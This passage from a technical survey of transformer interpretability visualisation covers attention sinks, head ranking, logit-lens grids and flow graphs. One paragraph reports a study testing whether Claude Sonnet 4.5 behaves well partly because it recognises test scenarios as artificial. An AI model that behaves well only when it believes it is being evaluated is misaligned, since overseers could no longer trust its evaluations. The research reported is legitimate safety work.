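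A sink makes the rest of an attention pattern hard to see on a colour scale. If the first column takes 0.8 of every row, the other 2,047 tokens share the remaining 0.2, and on a scale from 0 to 1 they all look blank. Hiding every head above the threshold would still leave too many heads to view, about 1,360 in the 70-billion-parameter model.

### Why models have sinks

The softmax forces each row to sum to one, so a head must assign weight even when no token is relevant. The first token can receive this weight from every later position. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's key vector points in nearly the same direction as the queries of other tokens, which gives it a high weight, while its value vector is much shorter than average, so the head adds little to the residual stream. When they trained models with sigmoid attention, whose weights don't have to sum to one, no sinks formed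 in models of up to a billion parameters.

Barbero and colleagues show this in a single head of Gemma 7B. The head attends sharply to the previous token when that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence marker. The apostrophe has the longest value vector in the example and the marker has the shortest, so the head outputs little when it uses the marker as an attention sink.

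Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, traced how the first token gets its unusual key. In Llama 2 7B:

1. The first token can attend only to itself, so the early attention steps apply the same fixed linear map to it in every text.
2. This map turns its hidden state towards a direction that the feed-forward part of layer 2 amplifies strongly. A few entries of the hidden state become enormous.
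3. Later layers normalise the hidden state before using it. The enormous entries dominate its length, so dividing by that length shrinks all the other entries to almost nothing.
4. What remains is nearly the same vector whatever the token, which gives each head a nearly constant key. Heads whose queries lie close to that key become sink heads.
5. The feed-forward part of layer 31, out of 32, cancels the enormous entries.

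Of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary, 99.65% trigger this process when they come first. Full stops and line breaks can trigger it elsewhere because they attend mostly to themselves in the early layers. This also affects token projections because the logit lens normalises the hidden state too. Its column for the first position should therefore look nearly the same for any text between layers 2 and 31, and is best left out of the grid.

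The enormous entries are not necessary for sinks, however. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, changing one design choice at a time. Adding an extra normalisation after each block cut the largest entry from 3,818 to 520, but the sink rate only fell from 46.0% to 44.7%. Reducing the size of each head had a much larger effect: with 8 numbers per query and key instead of 128, the sink rate fell to 4.1%.

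Researchers disagree about whether models need sinks. Barbero and colleagues argue that they do, because attention mixes information between positions at every layer, and too much mixing would make the hidden states indistinguishable. When they replaced one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, the change spread much further through the model if they had removed the beginning-of-sequence marker. They also trained small models on the same amount of text, cut to different lengths. Models trained on 128 tokens at a time formed almost no sinks, while those trained on longer pieces formed many.

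Sun and colleagues, by contrast, removed the sinks by adding a gate, a learned factor that scales each head's output depending on the current token, and the model predicted text about equally well. The two results are compatible because a gate, like a sink, can switch a head off. The gating test used sentences from web text, so it doesn't settle whether sinks help with long texts, where Barbero and colleagues expect them to matter most.

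### Masking the first token

The usual remedy is to leave the first column out of the picture and rescale the rest of each row:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{1 - A_{i1}} \qquad (j > 1)$$

Removing the first token and rescaling the remaining weights makes the rest of the pattern visible but hides how active the head is. Suppose one head gives 0.97 to the first token, 0.02 to "nurse" and 0.01 to all other tokens combined, while another gives 0.10, 0.60 and 0.30. After rescaling, "nurse" has two thirds of the weight in both pictures, although the second head attends to it thirty times as strongly. Drawing $1 - A_{i1}$, the total weight on tokens other than the first, as a narrow strip beside the rows, or using it to set their opacity, keeps this information.

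Masking changes only the picture, but deleting the beginning-of-sequence marker from the input can break the model. In small models that Barbero and colleagues trained with this marker always in first place, deleting it removed the attention sink but raised the prediction loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The attention patterns are cleaner after deletion, but they come from a model that no longer predicts text well.

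Other sinks stay visible after masking, and rescaling makes them look stronger. Computing $\alpha_k$ for every position finds them. Su and colleagues give a rule that flags a position when the total weight it receives is more than some multiple of the average, such as 1,000 times. Because each row sums to one, the average is 1, and no position can receive more than the number of tokens. With a factor of 1,000, the rule can't flag anything in a text of 1,000 tokens or fewer.

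A sink may also carry information. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites an analysis in which the sink holds global information that shapes the output. This is a reason to mention the masking in the caption, even if the sink adds little in most heads.

### Weighting attention by the value vectors

A better correction multiplies each weight by the length of the value vector it applies to:

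$$w_{ij} = A_{ij}\,\|v_j\|$$

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the token's value vector usually makes a sink fade without masking, because the sink's value vector is short. For example, a first token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.05 scores 0.045, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 2 scores 0.2. Unlike rescaling, this method keeps inactive heads faint.

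The value vector passes through the head's output matrix $W_O^h$ before it reaches the residual stream, and that matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others. Multiplying $A_{ij}$ by the length of $W_O^h v_j$ therefore gives a more faithful measure of what position $j$ contributes. Neither measure accounts for direction. Two long contributions can cancel each other, and a long contribution may have no effect on the token of interest.

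### Ranking heads

Even with sinks under control, nobody can read 5,120 patterns, so the next step is to choose a few dozen heads. The simplest score is the length of a head's output at position $i$:

$$\left\|\, W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j \,\right\|$$

This finds the heads that change the hidden state most, whatever the change is for. To find the heads that matter for a particular answer, one can project the output instead. Let $o^h$ be the vector that head $h$ adds to the residual stream. Its direct effect on the token scores is

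$$\Delta^h = \frac{1}{\mathrm{RMS}}\, W_U\, o^h$$

where RMS is the root mean square of the final hidden state and $W_U$ includes the normalisation's learned weights. One forward pass gives $\Delta^h$ for every head. It leaves out indirect effects, in which a head changes the output by changing what later layers do.

*Dodrio* (Wang, Turko and Chau, 2021) is a browser tool that replaces the thumbnails with a grid of circles, one for each head. It shows the 144 heads of BERT-base, but a grid of 80 × 64 circles, enough for 5,120 heads, would also fit on a screen. The size of a circle shows the head's importance. Its colour runs from blue for heads that follow grammar to red for heads that follow meaning, and darker shades mean a closer match to either. Some older scores for heads fail on models with attention sinks.

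Dodrio computes a head's grammar score by treating the token that each word attends to most as its predicted grammatical partner. The score is the head's accuracy on the type of relation it predicts best. The meaning score compares the total attention each token receives with the token's sentiment or its importance to the model's prediction. The default importance score is the head's largest attention weight, averaged over a set of texts. This score fails to distinguish heads in DistilBERT, a compressed BERT, where every head scores close to 1. In a model such as LLaMA-2, it would rank the strongest sink heads first, because their largest weight is close to 1. Dodrio can also rank heads by the gradients of their attention weights, which is safer for a large model.

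Averaging over heads has the same weakness. In *AttViz*, Škrlj, Eržen and colleagues (2020) plot the mean, entropy, standard deviation, maximum and minimum, over all heads, of the weight each token gives itself. The first token stood out in most of their documents, and they suggested that either pretraining had introduced a bias or the first word was relevant. In a LLaMA-style model, this result would be meaningless, because the first token can attend only to itself and always gets a weight of 1. In a model with thousands of heads, the maximum is also likely to be high for many tokens, since a single head is enough to raise it.

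### The Chinchilla study

Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, tested this approach on Chinchilla, a closed 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind with the same 80 layers of 64 heads as LLaMA-2-70B. They wanted to find out how it picks the letter of the correct answer on MMLU. Smaller versions can't do this. Chinchilla 7B scores 26% by letter, about the same as guessing, while Chinchilla 70B scores 68%.

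The prompts came from six topics that the model handles well and ended with an opening bracket, so that the next token had to be a letter. For every attention head and feed-forward part, Lieberum and colleagues computed the direct effect on the correct letter, subtracted the average effect on A, B, C and D, and averaged the results over 128 prompts. Of the 5,200 components, 45 (32 heads and 13 feed-forward parts) accounted for 80% of the total positive effect. Copying the outputs of all 45 from one prompt into another with a different correct letter moved most of the model's performance to the first prompt's letter.

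They then looked at the value-weighted patterns of the 32 heads, which fell into four rough groups:

| Group | What the head reads from the last position |
|---|---|
| Correct letter | The letter of the correct answer |
| Uniform | All four letters about equally |
| Single letter | Mostly one fixed letter, whichever answer is correct |
| Amplification | The last few tokens, perhaps to strengthen what is already there |

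The attention patterns show that the correct-letter heads read the letters themselves, rather than copies of the letters stored at the text of each answer. A letter's position can't contain information about the answer text that follows it, so the last position must get information about which answer is correct from elsewhere. Another group of heads, which Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, appears to provide it by reading the text of the correct answer. The correct-letter heads then use that information to select a letter.

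The most prominent content gatherer, head 18 in layer 24, also shows the weakness of ranking by direct effect. Patching it had a total effect on the output far larger than its direct effect, because it works mainly through the correct-letter heads. The two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller total effects, and Lieberum and colleagues have no satisfying explanation for this.

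Finding out what the correct-letter heads represent proved harder. These heads compare vectors with 128 dimensions, but they worked equally well on ordinary questions when only three dimensions were kept. Lieberum and colleagues guessed that the three dimensions encode a position in a list, such as "second item". They tested this by changing the prompts while keeping the three dimensions fitted on the original ones. New separators between the answers made no real difference. When they replaced A to D with random capital letters, the heads recovered only a third to a half of the loss. With the numbers 1 to 4, the model did poorly and these heads seemed to contribute nothing. Position in a list is therefore only part of what the heads represent, and the rest seems specific to the letters A to D.

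The study shows that a few dozen attention patterns can reveal where a 70-billion-parameter model gets a one-token answer. But the work took a lot of manual effort and covered only the last steps of one narrow task.

### Sentences instead of tokens

A long reasoning trace makes even one head hard to draw. At 10,000 tokens, a single pattern has 50 million weights. Grouping the tokens into sentences reduces this. For a sentence $a$ that reads from a sentence $b$,

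$$B_{ab} = \frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{i \in a}\sum_{j \in b} A_{ij}$$

where $|a|$ is the number of tokens in $a$. With 25 tokens per sentence, the trace has 400 sentences and the pattern has about 80,000 cells, few enough to draw legibly. Each row still sums to one. Long sentences tend to score higher simply because they contain more tokens, and dividing by $|b|$ as well corrects for this.

It is best to remove attention sinks before grouping tokens into sentences. Otherwise the first sentence gets credit for the heavy attention on its first token, and any sentence can look important just because its full stop is a sink. Many heads also favour recent text, so attention to a sentence twenty places back is notable only if it is higher than usual for that distance. The heads still have to be ranked first, because averaging them all would obscure the patterns in the few relevant ones.

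### Attention rollout

Attention rollout combines all the layers into one picture. It averages the heads in each layer into a single matrix $\bar{A}_l$, mixes this with the identity matrix $I$ to account for the residual stream, and multiplies the layers together:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{A}_L + I)\cdots\tfrac{1}{2}(\bar{A}_1 + I)$$

Row $i$ of $R$ is meant to show how much each input token contributed to position $i$ after the last layer. One can think of the row as a walk down through the layers. At each layer, half the weight stays where it is and the other half moves to the positions that attention reads from.

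Sinks ruin this picture in a deep model. The first token can attend only to itself, so weight that arrives there never leaves. If every layer gives the first token a share $s$, then each layer moves $s/2$ of the remaining weight there, and after $L$ layers the share left on all other tokens is

$$\left(1 - \frac{s}{2}\right)^L$$

For $s = 0.5$, this is about 3% at 12 layers and about $10^{-10}$ at 80. Barbero and colleagues found that almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt goes to the first token in Llama 3.1 405B. At that rate, the remainder would be about $10^{-28}$ after 126 layers. Rescaling it would make the picture readable, but the picture would show only the rare paths that avoid the sink in all 126 layers.

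Masking the first token beforehand only delays the problem, because weight then can't leave the second token. If the second token gets just 5% of the attention in each layer, 13% of the weight remains elsewhere after 80 layers. A better fix is to move the sink's weight onto the diagonal, so that a switched-off head leaves its position unchanged. This assumes that the sink contributes nothing.

Even without sinks, rollout ignores the value vectors and the feed-forward layers, and it assumes that attention contributes as much as everything already in the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues proved that a similar sum over paths of attention weights bounds how strongly one token can affect another. However, the bound includes a constant raised to the power $L$, and their proof treats the attention weights as fixed when the input changes. A tiny rollout value at 80 layers is therefore not evidence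 that a token had no effect.

### Grouped-query, sliding-window and linear attention

The groups of eight heads that share keys in LLaMA-2-70B also share values, a memory-saving design called grouped-query attention. Each head still has its own queries and therefore its own pattern, so there are still 5,120 patterns to draw. The heads in a group have the same value lengths $\|v_j\|$, so any difference between their value-weighted pictures comes from their queries, which makes it useful to draw them side by side. Their output matrices still differ, so heads with similar patterns can add different vectors to the residual stream.

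Sliding-window layers are easier to draw because their patterns are diagonal bands. In Muse Glimmer 30B, these layers reach back only 2,048 tokens, so for a text of 32,768 tokens, a band contains about an eighth of the weights of a full pattern. Any stripe at the first token ends where that token leaves the window. The area outside the band is blank, but the model can still use earlier text because information can move through several windows in successive layers or through the layers with full attention.

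Linear-attention layers have no softmax pattern to draw. In the simplest version, the output at position $i$ is $\sum_{j \le i}(q_i \cdot k_j)\,v_j$, so a tool can save the queries and keys and compute a score for each pair of positions. These scores can be negative and don't sum to one, so they need a different colour scale from ordinary attention. Versions that fade or partly overwrite their stored summary of earlier positions need extra factors in the score. Rollout needs ordinary attention weights at every layer, so it doesn't work for models with linear-attention layers, such as Kimi K3.

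Some recent models also try to prevent attention sinks. Su and colleagues list Qwen3-Next, which uses gates; GPT-OSS and MiMo-V2-Flash, which use a learned bias; and LongCat-Flash, which adds a penalty during training. With gates, a head can show a sharp attention pattern while its gate blocks nearly all of its output, so the visualisation should also show the gate's value. In GPT-OSS, the learned bias takes a share of the softmax without belonging to any token, so the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one. The missing part shows how far the head is switched off.

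### Do attention weights explain predictions?

Researchers have argued about whether attention weights give insight into what a model has learned since at least 2019, when Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation*. Wang and colleagues, who built Dodrio, acknowledge the dispute but cite later work to argue that the weights do.

One argument against relying on attention views is that a position can receive a large weight but contribute very little, as sinks show. Another is that by the middle layers, a hidden state contains information from many earlier positions, so a head that attends to the position of "nurse" may be using information stored there about the doctor rather than the word itself. Attention patterns also often fail to predict behaviour, as in Chlenski and colleagues' sentence-deletion tests and Rana's experiments with forbidden words.

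The argument for visualising attention is that the weights are part of the computation. They determine which value vectors a head adds together, so changing them changes the head's output. Individual heads also behave consistently enough to test. Wang and colleagues found a head in BERT that links words to related nouns across many sentences, and the correct-letter heads in Chinchilla attend to a different letter when the correct answer changes.

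The two sides are partly answering different questions. Attention averaged over heads has little support as a ranking of which input words mattered. A single head's pattern is, by definition, an accurate description of where that head reads from. It can become part of an explanation once an intervention shows that the head matters, though even then it may explain very little. Chinchilla's single-letter heads add to the score of the correct answer, but most of them read the same letter whichever answer is correct, so their patterns alone can't show how the model chooses.

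## Summarising readings across many layers and positions

A token-projection grid needs to be reduced as much as an attention view does. For a 2,048-token chat in LLaMA-2-70B, the grid has 163,840 cells, and Lincroft and colleagues' browser tool fits only 8 to 12 layers on a screen. Every reduction leaves something out, and some also create patterns that the full grid doesn't contain.

### Drawing some of the layers and positions

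The simplest method is to skip layers. Lincroft and colleagues let users set a step between layers and fold the skipped ones into a band that can be reopened, which helps with the 126 layers of Llama-3.1-405B. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues report results for 25 evenly spaced layers, which would be a step of about 3.3 in an 80-layer model.

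With a large step between drawn layers, a plot misses anything that appears and disappears between them, and a change spread over three layers can look like a sudden jump. When Gurnee and colleagues compared the Jacobian lens's directions across layers, the layers fell into distinct blocks, but they note that sampling layers exaggerates how sharp the boundaries are and that some models change more gradually. A sensible approach is to use a coarse step to find a change, then draw every layer around it.

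They also renumber the 25 layers from 0 to 100, so that each layer's number gives its depth in the model as a percentage. Relative depth puts models of different sizes on one axis, but it doesn't show how many layers a change takes. A change that takes two layers covers 17% of the depth of GPT-2 small and 2.5% of LLaMA-2-70B, so it will look much more abrupt in the larger model.

The formula for relative depth matters for small models too. Dividing the layer number by the total puts layer 6 of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers, at 50%, while a scale that starts at 0 for the first layer puts it at 45%. In an 80-layer model the two formulas differ by at most 1.25 percentage points. Printing the number of layers beside the axis avoids most of the confusion.

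Leaving out the columns above commas and words like "the" is risky because these positions can hold a lot of information about the text. Razzhigaev and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the preceding text from one token's hidden states, pooled over all layers. Reconstruction worked best from determiners and punctuation, and nouns were among the hardest tokens to reconstruct from. Deleting common function words from MMLU prompts lowered Llama-3-8B's accuracy from 43.0% to 36.5%, and deleting punctuation lowered it to 41.9%. The deletions also made the prompts ungrammatical, so the drop in accuracy is weaker evidence than the reconstruction test.

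### One number per cell

A heatmap cell has room for the top token and one number, shown as a colour. These are the main choices, where $p_l$ is the projected distribution at layer $l$ and $L$ is the last layer:

| Number | Formula | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top token | $\max_v p_l(v)$ | All other candidates |
| Rank of a chosen token $v$ | 1 + the number of tokens more likely than $v$ | How far behind the leader it is |
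| Entropy | $-\sum_v p_l(v)\log_2 p_l(v)$ | Which tokens are likely |
| Divergence from the final distribution | $D_{KL}(p_L \parallel p_l)$ | Whether the gap comes from the model or the lens |
| Error on the text's next token $w$ | $-\log p_l(w)$ | What the model itself will predict |

Top-token probability is the easiest summary to read, but it discards the most information. Lincroft and colleagues show a logit-lens reading of a prompt about the Eiffel Tower in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At layer 20, in the row for "Tower", "France" ranks first and "Paris" third, so a grid of top tokens shows only "France".

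Plotting the rank of "Paris" would reveal it, but a token in second place may be almost tied with the first or a thousand times less likely. Ranks also need a logarithmic colour scale, because a move from 10th to 1st usually matters more than one from 10,010th to 10,001st.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread across tokens. It is 0 bits when one token has all the probability and about 15 bits when LLaMA-2's 32,000 tokens are equally likely. If the model divides its probability equally between "Paris" with and without a leading space, the entropy is 1 bit, although the answer is not in doubt. Entropy can also be low when the lens gives a high probability to a meaningless token.

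The code has to compute the divergence while the full distributions are in memory, before it discards all but the top ten tokens. The divergence is zero at the last layer by definition, so every plot ends with a fall to zero. Lens bias can account for much of the divergence at earlier layers, as in GPT-Neo-2.7B. It helps to draw the average curve for unrelated texts on the same plot and to interpret only departures from it.

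Razzhigaev and colleagues plot the error in predicting the text's actual next token. This suits a study of accuracy, but it penalises a layer for agreeing with the model when the model is wrong. In nostalgebraist's "175" example, a layer that already predicts the comma GPT-2 finally outputs would score badly because the text continues with "billion".

They also propose a measure that does not use the vocabulary. They fit the best single linear map $A$ from one layer's hidden states to the next layer's, then colour each cell by $\|A h_l - h_{l+1}\|$, which measures how much of the change the map fails to predict. A high value shows that something unusual happened to a token, but not what it was. The fit also requires many more tokens than the hidden state has entries (8,192 in LLaMA-2-70B), because with fewer tokens than entries the map can usually match every token exactly, making all the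 scores zero.

### The settling layer

The settling layer reduces a whole column to one number:

$$l^* = \min\{\,l : \text{the top token of } p_k \text{ equals the top token of } p_L \text{ for all } k \ge l\,\}$$

Very different columns can have the same settling layer. The numbers below are from two runs of an imaginary eight-layer model with a three-token vocabulary. Each group of three gives the probabilities of "Paris", "France" and "Rome", in that order.

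| Layer | Run 1 | Entropy (bits) | Rank of "Paris" | Run 2 | Entropy (bits) | Rank of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.49 | 3 | 0.20, 0.30, 0.50 | 1.49 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.50, 0.30 | 1.49 | 3 | 0.05, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.88 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.20 | 1.49 | 2 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 4 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 1.36 | 2 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 |
| 5 | 0.45, 0.50, 0.05 | 1.23 | 2 | 0.02, 0.08, 0.90 | 0.54 | 3 |
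| 6 | 0.60, 0.35, 0.05 | 1.19 | 1 | 0.60, 0.05, 0.35 | 1.19 | 1 |
| 7 | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.80, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 8 | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.54 | 1 | 0.90, 0.02, 0.08 | 0.54 | 1 |

In run 1 the top token is "Rome" at layer 1, "France" at layers 2 to 5 and "Paris" from layer 6. In run 2 it is "Rome" at layers 1 to 5 and "Paris" from layer 6. Both runs settle at layer 6, but in run 1 "Paris" rises gradually in probability and is nearly level with "France" by layer 5. In run 2 "Paris" stays last through layer 5, then suddenly replaces "Rome", a wrong answer that had a high probability.

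The rank of "Paris" shows the difference, and so does the divergence from the final distribution, which at layer 5 is 0.66 bits in run 1 and 4.62 bits in run 2. Entropy alone is misleading. In run 2 it is 0.54 bits at layers 3 to 5 and again at layer 8, so an entropy heatmap would show confidence dipping briefly and then recovering, but not that the answer had changed.

Skipping layers can change the layer at which a run appears to settle. If a plot included only layers 1, 4 and 8, both runs would appear to settle at layer 8. The apparent settling layer can also be too early if the top token changes briefly at a skipped layer.

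A participant in the workshop run by Lincroft and colleagues found an example in Llama-3.1-8B, using a prompt that listed male and female word pairs and ended in "pilot:". Several layers ranked "steward" highly before the final layer settled on "co", presumably the start of "copilot". The settling layer for this column would be the last one, which leaves out the earlier "steward" rankings that made the example interesting.

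Averages over a text also depend on which tokens it contains, because easy tokens tend to settle earlier. *InTraVisTo* (Brunello, Rigamonti and colleagues, 2025), which presents a visualisation tool for models such as Mistral and Llama, reports from manual trials that the jump to high probabilities comes earlier when the next token is more obvious. Katz and Belinkov (2023), in *VISIT*, found something similar in GPT-2 medium. Correct factual answers gained high probability from about the middle layers, while wrong predictions, mostly function words, had moderate probability from earlier on. A text with more function words may therefore have a lower average settling layer than another text, even if the model treats each kind of word the same way in both. Comparing two models on the same tokens avoids this problem.

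### Following chosen tokens

Gurnee and colleagues built their viewer to show both the top tokens and how the ranks of particular tokens change across layers and positions. The left column has the prompt at the top, followed by a table of the top token at every layer and position, and a heatmap of the ranks of tokens that the user has pinned. The second column lists the full readings for one position across layers, and the third lists them for one layer across positions. Both include line charts of each pinned token's rank.

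In one example, the prompt to Claude Sonnet 4.5 is "Count to five and introspect deeply," and the model only counts to five. Under the Jacobian lens, the pinned words "halfway" and "done" track its progress, though neither appears in the prompt or the reply. Words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness" stay near the top until the last few layers, where the readings switch to the predicted next token.

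A pinned-token heatmap shows a word's rank at every layer and position, even where the rank is too low for a table of top tokens. It leaves out every word the user didn't pin. Users also tend to pin words they have already noticed in the table, and the heatmap then repeats that observation rather than independently supporting it.

In a large grid, some striking words will turn up by chance. If each of the 163,840 cells in the LLaMA-2-70B example lists its top 25 tokens, the lists have about 4.1 million entries. The vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so each appears 128 times on average. A few appearances of "deception" would therefore mean little. Pinning unrelated words of similar frequency, or the same word on unrelated prompts, shows how many appearances to expect by chance.

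The rule for combining layers into a single count can change the conclusion. Gurnee and colleagues had a model read lists of unrelated words and checked at each comma which of the words so far ranked in the Jacobian lens's top 25. About six words ranked there in at least one layer of the middle range, but only one or two did so at any given layer.

They also report the share of cells in which a word appears. While Sonnet 4.5 described its own stream of consciousness, "thinking" was among the top ten tokens in 58% of the cells they examined and "feeling" in 17%. They chose which words to display by how much more often each appeared here than on prompts unrelated to experience, which filters out words that are common everywhere. But adjacent layers share most of their hidden state, so a single occurrence that persists through five of the displayed layers is counted five times.

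### Merging related tokens

One idea often appears as several tokens, including different spellings, translations and fragments. Adding up their probabilities gives a single value for the group $S$:

$$P_l(S) = \sum_{v \in S} p_l(v)$$

For ranks, the usual choice is the best rank of any token in the group.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaves well partly because it recognises a scenario as artificial. They grouped 28 tokens that express this recognition, including whole words such as "fake" and "simulation" and fragments such as "artific" and "simul", and removed the tokens' directions from the hidden states. They chose the tokens from those that ranked in the top 20 somewhere in six test prompts.

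A group like this could also be tracked in a grid, but 28 tokens have 28 chances to rank highly, so the group's best rank will usually look better than a single word's. Some fragments in the group are also ambiguous, such as "experi", which could begin "experiment" or "experience". Choosing the group before looking at the grid and comparing it with random groups of the same size reduces both problems.

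Leaving related tokens separate can be just as misleading. After a model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the Jacobian lens showed "whale", "fish", "submarine" and "ocean". When a list of 80 words came from one category, nearly all 80 were in the top 25 after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. Counting each as a remembered word would include words the model could not have remembered. The readings make more sense as a single category, which the lens can only show through its members.

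### Decomposition into a few token directions

Merging by hand requires someone to decide which tokens belong together. Sparse decomposition reduces the redundancy automatically by looking for a small set of token directions that together approximate the hidden state:

$$h_l \approx \sum_{i=1}^{k} c_i\,v_i, \qquad c_i \ge 0$$

Each $v_i$ is one token's direction at that layer. For the Jacobian lens it is a row of $W_U J_l$. Gurnee and colleagues find the directions with an algorithm called gradient pursuit:

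1. Start with the whole hidden state as the remainder.
2. Add the direction that best matches the remainder.
3. Adjust the weights of all the chosen directions to reduce the error, keeping them non-negative.
4. Subtract the new approximation from the hidden state to get the next remainder, and repeat until there are $k$ directions.

A constructed example shows how this decomposition differs from listing the top tokens. Suppose all directions have length 1, "spider" and "eight" are at right angles, and the hidden state is 3 times "spider" plus 2 times "eight". The direction for "spiders" has a cosine of 0.9 with "spider" and 0 with "eight". The inner products with the hidden state are then 3 for "spider", 2.7 for "spiders" and 2 for "eight", so the top two tokens are "spider" and "spiders". The decomposition takes "spider" first, which leaves 2 times "eight", so it takes "eight" next.

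Gurnee and colleagues chose $k$ by adding directions until the next one improved the approximation less than a direction from a random set of the same size would. At a typical position, $k$ was near zero in the first third of the layers and levelled off at about 25 in the middle layers. As with the list of animals, several of the 25 directions may belong to one idea.

The approximation leaves out most of the hidden state. There are more token directions than entries in the hidden state, so different sets of tokens can fit it about equally well, and a different algorithm may return a different list. The decomposition may also omit a token because it is similar to one already selected. It is therefore best to print the ordinary top tokens next to the decomposition, along with the share of variation it explains.

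### VISIT and flow graphs for GPT-2

A flow graph shows which component produced a reading, which grids and lists don't. It draws the vectors in a forward pass as nodes and connects each one to the vectors computed from it. Katz and Belinkov developed this approach on GPT-2. They first tested which vectors inside the attention part can be labelled with tokens, using GPT-2 medium and 100 prompts from CounterFact, a set of factual statements such as "The capital of Norway is". They chose only from the prompts that the model completes correctly, about 8% of the set.

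To compare two vectors, they projected both with the logit lens and measured the overlap of their top 50 tokens, $T_{50}$:

$$I_{50}(x_1, x_2) = \frac{|T_{50}(x_1) \cap T_{50}(x_2)|}{50}$$

Two random vectors score about 0.002. The main results were:

- A head's raw output had almost no tokens in common with the output of the attention part. After multiplication by the head's section of the output matrix $W_O$, the overlap grew with depth, apart from a drop in the final layers. A head's output should therefore be projected only after this multiplication.
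- Only the few heads with the longest output vectors in each layer had a clear overlap with the attention part's output.
- Within a head, only the value vectors with the highest attention weights had much overlap with the head's output.
- Queries and keys had almost no overlap with each other or with the values, whichever way they were projected.

The overlaps between heads and outputs looked similar in GPT-2 XL. They also looked similar in GPT-2 medium on CounterFact prompts chosen at random, regardless of whether the model completed them correctly.

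A full graph of even GPT-2 small has many thousands of nodes, so VISIT prunes it, guided by these results. It scores each edge by the attention weight or activation it represents, or by the length of the vector where vectors are added together. It then keeps the highest-scoring edges at each step and removes nodes left with no edges. All the attention heads stay, but only the most active feed-forward neurons and the value vectors that receive the most attention are kept. VISIT labels each node with its top projected token and colours it by how highly it ranks the model's final prediction. Thicker edges have higher scores.

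For the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of", the attention part of one layer raises the probability of "Tokyo" from under 1% to 25%. Its two largest heads are labelled "Yamato", an old name for Japan, and "cities". A reader can trace the edges back to a value vector from the word "Japan".

However, the labels don't combine as this example suggests, because each describes a vector in isolation, which can differ greatly from the vector's effect when added to the residual stream. Katz and Belinkov also examined "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" in GPT-2 small. In layer 10, the attention output alone projects to "John", with "Mary" at about 2%. After the model adds this output to the residual stream, the sum gives "Mary" almost 93%.

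On the same prompt, the graph matched earlier findings by Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), who had used interventions to find heads that promote or suppress "Mary". One of the suppressing heads ranks "Mary" last in VISIT's projection. This supports the graph as a quick way to find candidates, at least in a well-studied small model.

Pruning by strength can also keep the wrong neurons. In each of layers 18 to 23 of GPT-2 medium, at least one of the 4,096 feed-forward neurons was among the 100 most active on more than 85% of the prompts. These neurons have unusually large weights but spread their probability over many tokens, so they probably change the prediction very little. To make such cases visible, VISIT uses entropy to shade the edges where vectors are added.

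Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that the overlap score misses synonyms, that neurons with low activation may still matter, and that they ran no causal tests of their own. They studied only English GPT models and took their measurements from factual statements.

### Flow graphs for larger models

VISIT draws a query node and an output node for every head, so LLaMA-2-70B would need 10,240 nodes for its heads alone. VISIT can draw a few consecutive layers at a time, but this leaves out what earlier layers contributed.

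Brunello and colleagues use larger units. InTraVisTo has one node for each attention part, feed-forward part and running sum, at each position and layer, and draws them as a Sankey diagram, in which the width of a band represents an amount of flow. The share that the tool assigns to attention at layer $l$ and position $i$ depends only on vector lengths:

$$c_{l,i} = \frac{\|a_{l,i}\|}{\|a_{l,i}\| + \|h_{l-1,i}\|}$$

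It starts at the output and works down, dividing the flow $F$ at each layer between the same position and the positions that attention reads from:

$$F_{l-1,j} = (1 - c_{l,j})\,F_{l,j} + \sum_{i \ge j} \bar{A}_{l,ij}\,c_{l,i}\,F_{l,i}$$

Here $\bar{A}_l$ is the average attention pattern over all heads in the layer. The method is attention rollout with a measured share instead of the fixed half, so attention sinks distort it in the same way. The published diagram shows only the last 5 of 32 layers, and users can hide all but the strongest attention edges. Both settings make the diagram easier to read, but showing only the last 5 layers also hides how much flow ends up at the first token in the layers below.

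InTraVisTo also draws a heatmap, which by default uses a mixture of the input and output matrices as its projection:

$$W^{(l)} = \left(1 - \frac{l}{L}\right)W_{\text{in}}^{\top} + \frac{l}{L}\,W_{\text{out}}$$

This makes the early layers of models with separate matrices easier to read without any training. But the mixture shifts from input to output with depth, so a column can change from the input token to the predicted token partly because the projection has changed. The layer where this happens is therefore not a reliable settling layer.

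Brunello and colleagues demonstrate the tool on an error by Mistral-7B-Instruct, which wrote 43234381 instead of 43234831 when asked to reverse 13843234. In the heatmap, the first wrong digit, a 3, reached high probability one layer later than the correct digits. The output of a feed-forward part four layers from the end projected to "8", the correct digit. In the flow diagram, that part had 1.7% of the flow, while the others in the same layer had at least 1.8%. The researchers suggest that the model computed the right digit and then failed to carry it forward.

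The "8" is a useful clue, but a difference of 0.1 percentage points in a measure based on vector length is too small to explain the error. With the direction for "8" inserted into the hidden state, the model wrote the digits in the right order but added an extra 3 at the end. This shows that pushing the hidden state towards "8" changes the output, but that would probably be true even if the model had never computed the digit itself.

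The LM Transparency Tool, as Brunello and colleagues describe it, shows the most relevant attention paths leading to a chosen hidden state. The graph can stay small even in a deep model because its size depends on how many paths someone keeps, not on the number of layers. But many weak paths, each too small to draw, may together matter more than the few that remain. Any pruned graph should therefore show what share of the total its visible edges account for.

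## Testing a picture before relying on it

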